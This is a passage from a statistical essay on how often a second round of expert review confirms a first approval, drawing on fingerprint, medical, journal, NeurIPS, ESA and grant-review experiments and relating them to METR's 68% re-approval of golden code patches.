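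| 10 weak | 10% | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| All 30 | | 15.5 | 11.6 | 3.9 |

The re-approval rate is 75%, although the reviewer applies the same standard both times. Fewer than a quarter of the second rejections are of weak work that was first approved by luck. Nearly two thirds are of borderline work, where either decision would have been defensible. This would fit the near misses among METR's rejected golden patches.

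The fingerprint study shows the same effect in real data. In 1,403 repeated decisions about whether a mark had enough detail to identify someone, the examiners first answered yes 860 times. The second time, they reversed 59 of those answers, a re-approval rate of 93%, but they also changed 85 other answers to yes, so the total number of yes answers rose to 886. Someone who rechecked only the original 860 would have thought the examiners had become stricter.

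METR's golden patches had all been approved before, so we can't tell from the 68% alone whether the maintainers were stricter than their projects had been. It would help to include human-written pull requests that the same projects had once rejected. Maintainers with noisy but unchanged standards would approve some of them, while maintainers who were simply stricter would approve hardly any.

Selection also affects retests of mistakes. In the initial fingerprint test, some examiners wrongly decided that two matching prints came from different fingers. Ulery and colleagues retested the examiners on 226 of these errors, and they repeated only 30%. But they also made new errors on other pairs, and their overall error rate did not change significantly.

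A single second opinion is not enough to show that a first decision was a mistake. In the melanoma study, the panel's verdict differed from the local hospital's diagnosis in 118 of the 792 cases, or 14.9%. All eight pathologists agreed with one another in only 11 of those 118 cases, which look like mistakes in the first diagnosis. In the other 107, at least one panel member disagreed with the panel's verdict, so many of them were probably hard cases.

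More care over the first decision may also prevent later reversals. At one of the eight hospitals, two people had to check every melanoma diagnosis, and doctors often examined unclear lesions with a special microscope before surgery. The panel disagreed with that hospital in 5.7% of cases, compared with about 18% at the others. The hospitals may have had different mixes of patients, so the extra checks may not explain the difference. Still, the comparison suggests that a merge approved after several rounds of review deserves more trust than one approved after a quick look.

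### Rejected work that was not bad

A rejection in everyday work can have even less to do with quality. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* examined why pull requests by AI coding systems were rejected, using a sample that included 353 rejections. The sample came from 9,799 closed pull requests with at least one human comment, all in GitHub projects with 500 or more stars (a rough measure of popularity). Two people independently read the comments, test results and closing notes for each pull request in the sample, and they agreed closely on how to classify them.

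Only 126 of the 353 pull requests (35.7%) showed a clear failure by the AI system, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change did not work. Another 110 (31.2%) had a reason related to the project's workflow. For example, someone had already submitted the same change, a newer one had replaced it, or the pull request had been inactive for too long. For the remaining 117 (33.1%), the researchers could find no reason, often because someone had closed the pull request without a comment.

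The 35.7% is a lower limit on the share of bad work. Some of the unexplained rejections were surely deserved, and if all of them were, the share would be 69%. The definition of a clear failure also focuses on code that does not work, while many of the objections from METR's maintainers were about code quality.

The mix of reasons also varied between AI systems. Clear failures made up 47.8% of the rejections for OpenAI Codex but 24.2% for Devin, whose pull requests more often ended for workflow reasons. The two systems worked in different projects with different habits, so these figures don't show that Devin wrote better code, and anyone who compared the systems by rejection rate alone would be comparing the projects as well.

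METR's design removes most of this problem because its maintainers had no duplicates or abandoned pull requests to close, and they gave a reason for each rejection. The 35.7% therefore cannot be used to correct METR's scores, but it is a reason to be cautious about studies that take merge decisions from public records and treat every rejection as a failure.

### Disagreement as information

Harnad, who edited the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, rejects the assumption, implied by the word "noise", that disagreement is unwanted. He was responding to the researchers who had repeated the National Science Foundation's reviews and concluded that a proposal's fate depended about half on luck. In his view, scientists agree mainly about what is already settled, while current research advances through argument, or "creative disagreement". Two experts who reach different verdicts on a new idea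 may both have good reasons, so it would be odd to call either verdict random.

Harnad also points out that reviewers do not make the final decision. At the foundation, a programme director read the reviewers' comments as well as their ratings, and tended to ask for more reviews when the first four disagreed strongly, taking the disagreement as a sign that the proposal needed a closer look. On this view, the director's decision is what needs to be reliable and valid, and a varied set of reviewers might improve it. Harnad says that experiments should test whether it does.

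The argument applies readily to code. One maintainer may reject a patch because it will be slow on large inputs, and another may accept it because hardly anyone uses large inputs. A third may notice a security risk that both missed. Forcing the three to agree in advance would lose information.

Differences of opinion between experts cannot explain why people disagree with themselves. An examiner who looks at the same two prints seven months later has the same evidence and belongs to the same school of thought. For prints from different fingers, examiners reversed their own decisions about 70% as often as two examiners disagreed with each other. Much of the apparent difference of opinion between examiners was therefore inconsistency within each of them. Inconsistency might account for a smaller share of disagreements about code, because maintainers have real differences of preference, whereas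 two prints either come from the same finger or do not.

Some of the evidence from grant review supports Harnad. Hesselberg and colleagues found about 15% more disagreement in reviews by specialists than in other reviews. They had expected less, which is what we should see if disagreement came mainly from ignorance. They suggest that specialists know more about the issues on which informed people differ, although the specialists may also have received the most complex applications. Reviewers who had to examine an application in depth disagreed about 6% less than ordinary panel members, so hasty reading may cause a little of the disagreement.

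In the fingerprint study, examiners who rechecked their own wrong "different finger" decisions avoided repeating about 70% of them. Ulery and colleagues estimate that another examiner would have avoided 81%. The benefit of a second person is real, but much of it arises because a few examiners made many of these errors, so a randomly chosen colleague was likely to be more accurate. Complementary points of view may have contributed little.

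Even well-founded disagreement can make a decision unstable. Hesselberg and colleagues compare a review process to a thermometer. A thermometer can still be trusted if two readings taken moments apart differ by 0.3 °C, but not if they differ by 3 °C, however good the reason for the difference. If other equally qualified reviewers would have reversed the decision, the result still depended on which reviewers the applicant happened to get.

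Harnad's defence works best where someone weighs the reasons. METR's scores had no equivalent of the programme director, because a single maintainer decided on each patch. A well-argued objection and a passing irritation both counted as one rejection. The 68% figure leaves out the information that Harnad wants to keep, though the stated reasons and progress ratings preserve some of it.

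## Papers reviewed twice by journals and conferences

Scientific journals and conferences choose papers through peer review. An editor or committee sends each manuscript to several experts, called reviewers or referees, and reads their reports before deciding whether to accept it. A few researchers have put the same papers through this process twice, and their results show how often experts confirm an earlier approval in real publication decisions.

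### Published articles under invented names

For *Peer-review practices of psychological journals* (1982), Peters and Ceci chose 12 research articles by psychologists at prestigious American departments, one from each of 12 well-regarded journals. They replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones, such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential", and resubmitted each article to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier.

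Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed, which ended the test for three of the articles. The other nine went through full review, and the journals rejected eight of them. Sixteen of the 18 referees advised against publication, and the editors agreed. The stated reason was often "serious methodological flaws".

The re-approval rate was therefore one in nine, or 11%. These journals normally accepted about 20% of submissions, so articles that had already passed review once did no better than new ones. In *Barriers to Scientific Contributions*, a commentary published with the study, Armstrong (1982) points out that 11% and 20% are not significantly different. If each of the nine articles had a 20% chance, the journals would accept one or none about 44% of the time. The true re-approval rate could be anything from under 1% to about 48%.

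Armstrong considers two explanations especially likely. One is that acceptance depends so much on luck that an earlier success is little help in predicting the next result. The other is bias. The referees could see the names on the manuscripts and may have judged the work more harshly because it seemed to come from unknown people at unknown places. Peters and Ceci thought bias the better explanation, and Armstrong agreed. But either luck or bias would lead to a low re-approval rate. Comparing that rate with the usual 20% acceptance rate doesn't show which explanation is right, because the 20% covers submissions from both famous and obscure institutions, and the rate for obscure ones alone may have been much lower.

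A second set of articles under famous names would have helped, but nine more would still have been too few. If the journals had accepted four of those nine, compared with one in the first set, a gap at least that wide would arise by chance about 29% of the time.

Only two referees in the nine cases recommended publication, and both had judged the same manuscript. If each referee had decided independently and at random, the chance of that would be 1 in 17, so the two were probably reacting to something about the manuscript. Armstrong suspected the title page, which carried the name Wade Johnston and a real institution, the University of North Dakota. When he asked nine colleagues which of the six institutions used in the experiment was the most prestigious, eight picked that one. But a journal rejected another undetected article that carried the same university's name.

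Behavioral and Brain Sciences (1982) printed the study with replies from more than two dozen researchers. Titles in Cambridge University Press' *Open Peer Commentary* (2010) include *When we practice to deceive*, on the ethics of the experiment, and *Rejecting published work: It couldn't happen in physics! (or could it?)*. Armstrong objected that Peters and Ceci had promised some journals confidentiality, so nobody else could check which articles they had used or read what the referees wrote. He also wanted someone to repeat the experiment at journals that hide authors' names from referees. A low re-approval rate there would point to luck, since referees who don't know an author's institution cannot hold it against the author.

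None of the rejections were on the grounds that the article added nothing new, which is another possible objection to a two-year-old finding. Armstrong described the experiment to 22 professors who had not heard of it and asked them to predict the results. On average, they expected 46% of the rejections to be on those grounds.

Later evidence makes the bias explanation more plausible. Google Research's *Understanding Bias in Peer Review* describes an experiment at WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining. Two reviewers of each paper could see who had written it and two could not. The reviewers who saw the names favoured famous authors and papers from top universities and companies. The experiment doesn't measure how much such bias contributed to eight rejections by psychology journals 35 years earlier.

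### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, has run much larger experiments. In 2014 its program chairs, who run the selection of papers, picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random and gave each to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, looked back on the experiment that they had organized as chairs. They had divided the reviewers between the committees at random. Each paper normally got at least three reviewers from each side, as well as an area chair, a senior researcher who oversees the reviews and helps make the decision. Four papers dropped out, and the committees made these decisions on the other 166:

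| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---:|---:|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

The committees judged the same papers in the same weeks under the same rules, and their decisions had real consequences. Their disagreements therefore cannot be due to changed standards or low stakes, which might explain some of the rejections in METR's study. The committees differed in who their reviewers were, what the reviewers happened to notice, how their discussions went, and how the authors answered them.

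Committee 1 accepted 43 papers and committee 2 accepted 44. Of these 87 acceptances, 44 were for papers that the other committee also accepted, so the re-approval rate was 50.6%. The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9% of the total. This was no great surprise, since Cortes had predicted 25%, Lawrence 20%, and the median guess in an online forecast was about 30%. Yet many researchers were shocked to hear that a rerun would replace half of the accepted papers, even though the 25.9% and 50.6% figures describe the same 43 disagreements.

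The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment to see whether decisions had become more random as the conference grew. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 882 papers. This time the committees didn't know that anyone else was reviewing the same paper. They also couldn't see the authors' names, which leaves little room for the bias that Peters and Ceci suspected.

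| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accept | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepts | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepts | 101 | 580 |
| Average acceptance rate | 26.2% | 22.7% |
| Re-approval rate | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Chance that the other committee accepts a rejected paper | 17.5% | 14.9% |

According to Cortes and Lawrence, the true re-approval rate in 2014 could be between about 38% and 64%, because so few papers were accepted that year. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, puts the range for 2021 at 43% to 55%. Huang also warns against confusing the re-approval rate with a similar figure for 2021, the 50.6% given by Beygelzimer and colleagues, which is the share of accepted papers that the other committee *rejected*.

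The figure in the last row falls from 17.5% to 14.9% because the two tables count papers differently. The 580 papers that neither committee accepted in 2021 include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, and the 2014 table has no such group. Without these 118 papers, the 2021 acceptance rate is 26.2%, and the chance that one committee accepts a paper the other rejected is 18.0%. Both are almost the same as in 2014.

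If a lottery accepted the same number of papers, the other committee's decision would make no difference. The re-approval rate and the chance that a rejected paper is accepted would both equal the acceptance rate, which was 26% in 2014 and 23% in 2021. Compared with this lottery, the real committees were about twice as likely to accept a paper that the other committee had accepted, and about two thirds as likely to accept one that it had rejected.

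Subtracting the last row of the table from the row above it gives a single measure of the committees' agreement, on a scale where a lottery gets 0 and perfect agreement gets 100. The difference is 33 percentage points for 2014 and 34.5 for 2021. When both sides accept the same share of papers, the difference equals Cohen's kappa.

Both experiments had flaws. The area chairs in 2014 knew which papers had a second committee and may have treated them more gently. In 2021, some authors put more effort into answering the committee that seemed friendlier, which could have made the decisions diverge. For 50 papers, they replied only to the committee that had given higher scores. But the conference accepted only two of those 50, so these papers can explain very few of the 203 split decisions.

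If the psychology journals had re-approved articles at NeurIPS's rate of about 50%, they would have had only a 2% chance of accepting no more than one of nine. Either their decisions were noisier than NeurIPS's, or something else, such as the invented names or the two-year gap, also counted against the articles.

### Why stricter selection is harder to repeat

NeurIPS picks a few of its accepted papers for talks or "spotlights" and shows the rest as posters. In 2021, two committees reviewed the same 882 papers and chose 29 and 25 of them for talks or spotlights. Only three papers were on both lists. On average, 88.8% of the papers on one committee's list were not on the other's.

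The area chairs had also marked some decisions as ones that could go the other way. Beygelzimer and colleagues used these marks to work out what would have happened with a stricter or more lenient threshold:

| What the committees accept | Acceptance rate (and lottery's re-approval rate) | Re-approval rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Talks and spotlights only | 3.1% | 11.2% |
| All but the weakest posters | 16.0% | 36.8% |
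| The papers they really accepted | 22.7% | 49.4% |
| Those papers and the nearest misses | 34.4% | 57.3% |

The re-approval rate is the average chance that a paper that passed one review would pass a second. It rises with every step towards leniency, although the reviewers and papers stay the same. A lower threshold raises every paper's chance of passing the second review, even the best paper's. It also makes the papers that pass the first review weaker on average, which lowers the rate, but usually not by enough to cancel the increase.

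Suppose a conference receives 10 excellent papers, 20 good ones and 70 weak ones. With a lenient threshold, their chances of acceptance are 95%, 70% and 10%. A committee accepts about 30 papers, and a second committee would accept 64% of those. If the conference raises the threshold, the chances fall to 45%, 10% and practically zero. A committee then accepts six or seven papers, and a second committee would accept only 34% of them, even though the reviewers are just as careful as before. The higher threshold excludes nearly all the weak papers, but it also makes the acceptance of an excellent paper depend partly on luck.

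Talks and spotlights may also be a special case. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that the people who choose them consider things like interest to a broad audience, which may be more subjective than a paper's score. The full results support this. When one committee chose a paper for a talk or spotlight, the other accepted it at least as a poster in 28 of 54 cases (52%), hardly more than the 49% for ordinary posters. That rate should have been close to 100% if a talk or spotlight were a sign of especially clear quality.

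As with other rare choices, reviewers disagreed about which papers to flag for extra checks by ethics specialists. One set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both.

In a smaller experiment at the European Symposium on Algorithms (ESA) in 2018, Hannah Bast, who chaired one of the conference's two tracks, had two 12-member committees each review all 51 of that track's submissions. *The ESA 2018 Track B Experiment* (Bast, 2018) reports that each committee accepted 11 papers, and seven papers were on both lists. That is a re-approval rate of 64%, compared with 22% expected if papers were accepted at random. With lists this short, one more or one fewer shared paper would change the rate by about nine points.

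In *From the NIPS Experiment to the ESA Experiment* (Communications of the ACM), Bast reports that one committee clearly rejected 20 papers and the other 17, and that neither considered accepting any paper the other had clearly rejected. Nine papers were clear acceptances for one committee, but the other rejected four of them and clearly accepted only two. If each committee had accepted only its best 10%, the re-approval rate would have fallen to 40%.

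Bast also compared how the two committees ranked the papers that had a chance of acceptance. The rankings were 46% similar before any discussion, on a scale where random rankings score 0% and identical ones 100%. Similarity rose to 63% after each committee had discussed the papers one by one, but further debate about the borderline papers did not raise it more. Since the two committees never talked to each other, the first round of discussion must have brought each closer to some common standard. Maintainers in METR's study reviewed patches alone, so they had no discussion to correct their judgments in this way.

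### What the committees disagreed about

After the 2021 conference, the chairs took the 203 split decisions, showed the other committee's reviews to area chairs and their supervisors, and asked what had happened. They got feedback on 99 of the papers. In 48% of the responses, the respondent considered the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement between the committees. In 45%, the respondent stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right.

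The comments describe three kinds of cases. Sometimes one committee was a little more generous, which one area chair called "noise on the decision frontier". In other cases, experts disagreed about the value of the work or the seriousness of its limitations. Sometimes one committee found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as a faulty proof or very similar earlier work.

The decisions also suggest that many of the papers were borderline. If we exclude cases where a committee had marked its decision as one that could go the other way, disagreement falls from 23% to 16%, which is still a lot. For 24 papers, the two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite verdicts.

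Outright mistakes seem to have been less common. The conference accepted any paper that at least one committee had recommended, unless it had a "fatal flaw", and it rejected only four papers for that reason. So in about 2% of the split decisions, the approval was a mistake serious enough to reverse. Lesser problems didn't count as fatal, so a larger share of approvals may have been unwise in milder ways.

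Cortes and Lawrence tried to measure how much of the disagreement is a matter of opinion. They used about 6,000 scores from the 2014 conference and divided each into three parts:

score = quality of the paper + leniency of the reviewer + this reviewer's own view of this paper.

The first part of a score is what all reviewers of a paper share. It had a variance of 1.28, compared with 0.24 for leniency and 1.27 for the reviewer's own view. The chairs could correct for leniency by comparing each reviewer's scores with those of other reviewers. About half of the variation left after this correction was what the chairs called "subjective". That half also includes occasion noise, which can't be separated from the reviewer's own view because no reviewer scored the same paper twice.

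More than half of the variation between single reviews may come from something other than shared quality. If shared quality accounted for half, the average scores of two separate three-person committees should have a correlation of about 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55, which implies that shared quality accounted for less than a third. Huang makes the same calculation for the 2021 experiment and gets between 26% and 32%. One explanation is that reviewers on the same committee adjust their scores after reading each other's reports. A model fitted only to their final scores would then overestimate how much they agreed about quality.

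Even people who know a paper well disagree about how good it is. In a survey that accompanied the 2021 experiment, co-authors who ranked the papers they had written together disagreed about which of two was better roughly a third of the time.

### Consistent decisions can still be wrong

These figures don't measure whether the committees chose the right papers. To look for evidence of that, Cortes and Lawrence counted how many later papers cited each one. Seven years after the 2014 conference, they found no significant correlation between reviewers' quality scores and the citations of the 414 accepted papers. They also traced 680 rejected papers, most of which had appeared elsewhere, and found a weak correlation of 0.22 among them. One of the rejected papers had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but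 bad at identifying good ones, which fits the results from ESA.

Cortes and Lawrence acknowledge that citations are an imperfect standard. Citations depend on fashion and visibility, and a rigorous paper on an unpopular subject may get few. The accepted papers had also all received fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores tends to weaken their correlation with anything else, an effect called range restriction. So the missing correlation shows that the scores were little help in predicting which accepted papers would become influential, but they may still have contained information about quality.

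Cortes and Lawrence also warn against making consistency a goal in itself, because committees can agree for bad reasons, such as a shared liking for long reference lists. They would rather committees make varied mistakes than always reject the same kind of good paper.

### Newer estimates

In October 2026, Huang described the two NeurIPS experiments as the only direct measurements of how often a second committee would change a decision. That overlooks ESA, but such experiments are rare, partly because they require so many extra reviews. Huang therefore tried to estimate this rate from public scores for 36,113 papers from 2017 to 2025 at ICLR, another large machine learning conference. Huang's model separates the quality of each paper from the noise in its reviews, then simulates two committees that judge it independently.

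In Huang's simulation, with four reviewers on each committee, between 60% and 77% of accepted papers pass again, depending on the year. These rates are probably too high. When Huang set the 2021 model to NeurIPS's acceptance rate, 58% of accepted papers passed again, compared with 49% at the real conference. The simulation leaves out randomness in the area chairs' final decisions, and adding some made the gap much smaller. Huang found no reliable sign that decisions had become less consistent over the nine years, although submissions grew about 24-fold.

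*APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human committees with AI models. Each model compared papers, and the researchers counted its top quarter as accepted. Models from the same company disagreed less often than the NeurIPS committees had, but some pairs from different companies disagreed more often than random selection would. The models were given reviews of the papers, while the NeurIPS committees had to produce their own. If two versions of a model learned similar preferences from similar training, their agreement may be of the kind that Cortes and Lawrence warn about.

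### Re-approval needs a comparison

The re-approval rate depends on how much reviewers approve in general as well as on how well they agree. If two groups of reviewers approve the same share of items, then, as Huang notes,

re-approval rate = 1 − disagreement rate / (2 × approval rate).

For the 2021 experiment this is 1 − 0.230 / (2 × 0.227), or 49%. With the same amount of disagreement, the result can look terrible or excellent:

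| | Strict reviewers | Lenient reviewers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of all items each group approves | 20% | 80% |
| Items on which the groups disagree | 20% | 20% |
| Re-approval rate | 50% | 87.5% |
| Chance that the other group approves a rejected item | 12.5% | 50% |
| Difference between the last two rows | 37.5 points | 37.5 points |

The lenient reviewers confirm more approvals because they approve most of the papers they see, including half of those the other group rejected, and not because they are better at recognizing the same good work.

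A small error in the approval rate can also change the answer. Communications of the ACM gives the overlap in the 2014 experiment as 43%, not 51%. Cortes and Lawrence explain that many early commentators used the whole conference's acceptance rate, about 23%, because they didn't have the figures for the two committees. The committees accepted 26% of the duplicated papers.

METR's maintainers re-approved 68% of the golden patches, a higher rate than at NeurIPS, but nobody knows how many ordinary human-written pull requests they would have approved under the same conditions. If they would have approved about 68% of those too, the earlier merge decisions did not help predict what they would accept. If they would have approved only 25%, they agreed with their projects' earlier decisions considerably better than the NeurIPS committees agreed with each other.

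A project's usual merge rate can't supply the missing baseline because, like the journals' 20% acceptance rate in the psychology experiment, it describes different submissions under different conditions. METR would need to put a random sample of first-draft human pull requests through the same review.

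## Grant applications reviewed twice

Every human-written patch that METR sent to maintainers was one their project had already accepted. Some researchers who repeated grant reviews included rejected applications too, so their results show how well the first decision predicts the second. Grant decisions also differ from merge decisions because a maintainer can accept every good patch, while a funder usually ranks the applications and pays for the best until the money runs out. An application can therefore fail simply because others did better.

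### Funded and rejected applications together

Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon published an early experiment of this kind in 1981. They took 150 applications that the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government funder of basic research, had recently decided on. The sample had 25 funded and 25 unfunded applications from each of three fields: chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. New reviewers then rated them by mail. Applications averaged between three and four reviewers in both rounds.

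The researchers ranked the 50 applications in each field twice, once by average original rating and once by average new rating. About 25% of the applications were in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. Both top halves have 25 places, so as many applications moved up as dropped out. The re-approval rate is therefore about 75%, compared with 50% if both rankings were random.

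Cole and colleagues called these cases reversals of the NSF's decisions, and concluded from them that an application's fate depends about half on the "luck of the reviewer draw". They presumably said half because a 25% reversal rate is midway between the 0% expected with perfect agreement and the 50% expected with a lottery.

Harnad objects to the word "reversal" because nobody made a second funding decision. The NSF's programme directors also read the reviewers' comments, and average ratings did not fully determine what they funded. By one statistical estimate, the ratings accounted for 92% of the variation in decisions in chemical dynamics but only 70% in solid-state physics. In economics a panel also discussed the applications, a step the experiment left out. A director could still have chosen to fund an application that dropped into the lower half of the new ranking.

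In 1975 the three programmes funded less than half of new applications, between 36% and 41%. With fewer places available, the re-approval rate would probably have been below 75%, just as it was lower at NeurIPS when the threshold was stricter.

Harnad also argues that counting the applications that changed sides only dramatises what the researchers already knew, which is that the two sets of average ratings had correlations of 0.60 to 0.66. The arithmetic supports him, because if both sets of averages follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.63 is enough to put about 28% of applications on opposite sides of the middle. The 25% figure is therefore not separate evidence of luck, although it makes the practical effect of such a correlation easier to understand.

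### Ratings that do not count

The 7% drop in the new reviewers' non-binding ratings is about 2.5 points on a scale from 10 to 50. Harnad finds it remarkable that the two sets of results were otherwise so similar.

A uniform drop in ratings could not affect the 25% figure, because the researchers compared rankings. It matters when reviewers apply a fixed standard, as METR's maintainers did. Suppose average ratings have a standard deviation of 6 points, the two sets of averages have a correlation of 0.62, and half the applications reach the pass mark the first time. If the second reviewers are as generous as the first, 71% of the approved applications pass again. If they rate everything 2.5 points lower, only 53% do, even though the correlation is unchanged.

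The NSF result shows that a modest change in strictness could greatly change a figure like METR's 68%. It doesn't show that METR's maintainers were too harsh. Low stakes could also make reviewers more lenient, since it is easy to accept code they will never have to maintain.

### Two panels for the same applications

Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC) was the setting for a closer parallel to the NeurIPS experiments. Researchers duplicated 60 applications for early-career funding and gave them to two independent panels, each with four reviewers. The panel members did not know which applications were part of the experiment. According to the results, which appeared in 2016, both panels funded 23% of the applicants and neither funded 60%. These shares correspond to 14 and 36 applications, which leaves ten split decisions. If the splits fell evenly, the table looks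 like this:

| | Panel 2 funds | Panel 2 rejects |
|---|---:|---:|
| Panel 1 funds | 14 | 5 |
| Panel 1 rejects | 5 | 36 |

If each panel funded five of the ten applications they disagreed on, each funded 19 in total and the other panel agreed on 14 of them, a re-approval rate of 74%. If the ten were divided unevenly, the two panels' re-approval rates differed. In the extreme case, one panel funded 24 applications and the other only 14. Across both panels, 28 of 38 approvals had the other panel's support, so the combined rate is 74% however the ten were divided. With so few applications, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 86%.

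The researchers also gave a chance-adjusted agreement of 0.75, which is higher than three common measures would give. Cohen's kappa would be about 0.61. The Brennan–Prediger coefficient, which assumes that each outcome is equally likely by chance, is 0.67 for two outcomes, and Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, is 0.71. The Brennan–Prediger coefficient would be 0.75 if there were three outcomes instead of two, because the panels would then be expected to agree a third of the time by chance. The researchers may have calculated their figure that way, but 0.61 is the better figure for comparing this experiment with others.

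Even 0.61 is well above the NeurIPS committees' 0.33 to 0.35. Applications from early-career researchers may be easier to judge because so much depends on the applicant's record. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, found that reviewers of US medical research applications agreed more about the investigator than about the project's significance, innovation or methods. They suggest that publications and past grants are easy to count, but add that such shortcuts can make reviewers consistent without making them right.

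### When 74% agreement is no better than chance

*Using simplified peer review processes to fund research* (Herbert, Graves and colleagues, 2015) tested two cheaper ways of reviewing on 72 real applications for NHMRC project grants. The official panels had 12 people, who read applications of about 100 pages. In the first cheaper method, panels of seven met to discuss only the nine-page research plan and the applicants' track records. In the second, two reviewers read the plan separately, as they would for a journal, and both had to agree that the project definitely deserved money.

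The smaller panels agreed with the official decision on 72% of the applications, and the pairs of reviewers agreed on 74%. Herbert and colleagues consider this reasonable agreement, but most applications fail under any method, so two unrelated methods would also agree most of the time. The official panels funded 15 of the 72 applications and the smaller panels funded 17, with six in common. Random choices would have given three or four. The pairs of reviewers funded six applications, only one of which the official panels had also funded. Random choices would also have given about one.

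Herbert and colleagues took 75% as the lowest acceptable agreement, based on a survey of Australian researchers. The survey asked people to imagine that a panel had funded 20 out of 100 applications, and to say how many of those 20 a second panel should also choose, so the 75% is a re-approval rate. A second panel that confirmed 15 of the 20 and replaced the other five would meet that threshold, but would agree with the first panel on 90% of all the applications. The 75% should therefore be compared with the share of official choices that the smaller panels confirmed, which was six out of 15, or 40%.

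The next table counts approvals from both sides together, as with the 60 early-career applications:

| Reviews compared | Applications | Re-approval rate | Rate in a lottery |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| NSF reviewers and new reviewers | 150 | 75% | 50% |
| Two NHMRC early-career panels | 60 | 74% | 32% |
| Official and smaller NHMRC panels | 72 | 38% | 22% |
| Official NHMRC panels and pairs of reviewers | 72 | 10% | 12% |

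The first two rates are almost equal, but the early-career panels did better because they had more room to disagree, with only about a third of their applications funded, compared with half in the NSF experiment. The last two rows reflect more than noise, because the reviewers had different material and approval rules. The same caution applies to any experiment that changes the conditions of the second review, as METR's did by removing the discussion and the automated checks.

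Other double reviews had similar results. Herbert and colleagues report that two Canadian funders disagreed on 27% of 248 applications, and that two Finnish panels disagreed on 31% to 35% of 65. When reviewers sorted the Canadian applications into clearly fundable and the rest, Cohen's kappa was 0.44, a little below the 0.50 implied by the NSF experiment.

### Simulated panels

Second panels are expensive, so Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011) simulated them in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*. They used the scores that the NHMRC's 45 panels gave in 2009 to 2,705 project applications, of which 620 received funding. Each panel had seven to 13 members.

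In a method called the bootstrap, statisticians draw one panel member's score for an application at random, put it back, and repeat this until they have as many scores as before. Some members' scores will turn up twice and others not at all, so the average shifts a little. Doing this for every application produces a new ranking and a new list of winners. Statisticians repeat the whole process many times to see how much the results vary.

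Graves and colleagues found that 255 of the 620 funded applications stayed above the funding line in every simulated ranking. The other 365, or 59%, sometimes fell below it. Among the rejected applications, 1,662 never reached the line and 423 sometimes did.

An application counts as sometimes unfunded even if it misses the line in only one of many simulated rankings, so 59% is not the share of funded applications that a second panel would have rejected. If most of the 365 rarely missed the line, the re-approval rate would be much higher than 41%.

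The simulation also leaves out some of the differences between real panels. It reuses the opinions of people who sat in the same room and heard the same discussion, usually led by one or two members who had studied the application closely. In one panel, the members all agreed on the score for each of six applications, and these stayed funded in every simulation. Resampling identical scores cannot produce disagreement, but a different panel, with a less enthusiastic lead reviewer, might have scored the same applications lower.

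For this reason, Graves and colleagues predicted that two real panels would differ more than their simulated ones. They proposed testing this with two panels, neither of which would know whether its scores would decide the funding. The later early-career experiment was similar, but it can't settle the prediction because it involved a different scheme and smaller panels.

### Applications that had all succeeded

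Elizabeth Pier, Molly Carnes and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison got the most pessimistic result. They did not have access to records of real reviews at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, so they recreated the process with experienced NIH reviewers (Hamilton 2018, *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*). The 43 reviewers rated 25 real applications, all of which had eventually won NIH funding. The researchers considered an application excellent if it had won funding immediately and good if it had won funding only after revision.

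In the 2018 analysis, the reliability of the ratings was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14. Two ratings of the same application were no more alike than two ratings of different applications. The researchers concluded that the result of a review seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research.

They also counted the strengths and weaknesses that each reviewer listed. Each reviewer's scores matched their own criticisms, but reviewers differed in how they turned criticisms into a score, so a list of weaknesses that led one person to a poor score might have led another to a good one. The reviewers also disagreed about the strengths and weaknesses themselves.

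Discussion increased agreement within panels but not between them. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance. Alpha was 0.08 among individual reviewers before they met. After discussion, it was 0.67 among members of the same panel and −0.05 between panels. The two ESA committees, by contrast, moved closer to each other through separate discussions, although they were judging everything from clear acceptances to clear rejections.

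Hesselberg and colleagues warn that panel members may agree because they defer to a senior colleague or stick to the first opinion they hear. A panel that reports a single agreed score also hides any remaining disagreement. If METR had asked groups of maintainers to make joint decisions, strong agreement within each group would not have shown that another group would decide the same way.

Pier told Hamilton that the team did not mean to suggest peer review was flawed, only that it could be improved. They proposed that reviewers remove the weaker applications and let a lottery choose among the rest. Others cited the zero as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary.

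### Range restriction

That stronger conclusion doesn't follow, because all 25 applications had already succeeded. Reliability is the variance in quality divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the reviewers' errors. Choosing only good applications reduces the variance in quality but not the reviewers' errors, so reliability falls, an effect called range restriction.

Suppose five applications deserve 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 points, and each reviewer's score is equally likely to be two points too high or two points too low. The variance of the errors is 4.

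| Applications reviewed | Variance in quality | Reliability of one reviewer |
|---|---:|---:|
| All five | 8 | 8 / (8 + 4) = 0.67 |
| The best two | 1 | 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.20 |

The reviewers are equally accurate in both rows. If the best two applications had deserved the same score, reliability would have been zero, because there would have been no real difference to detect.

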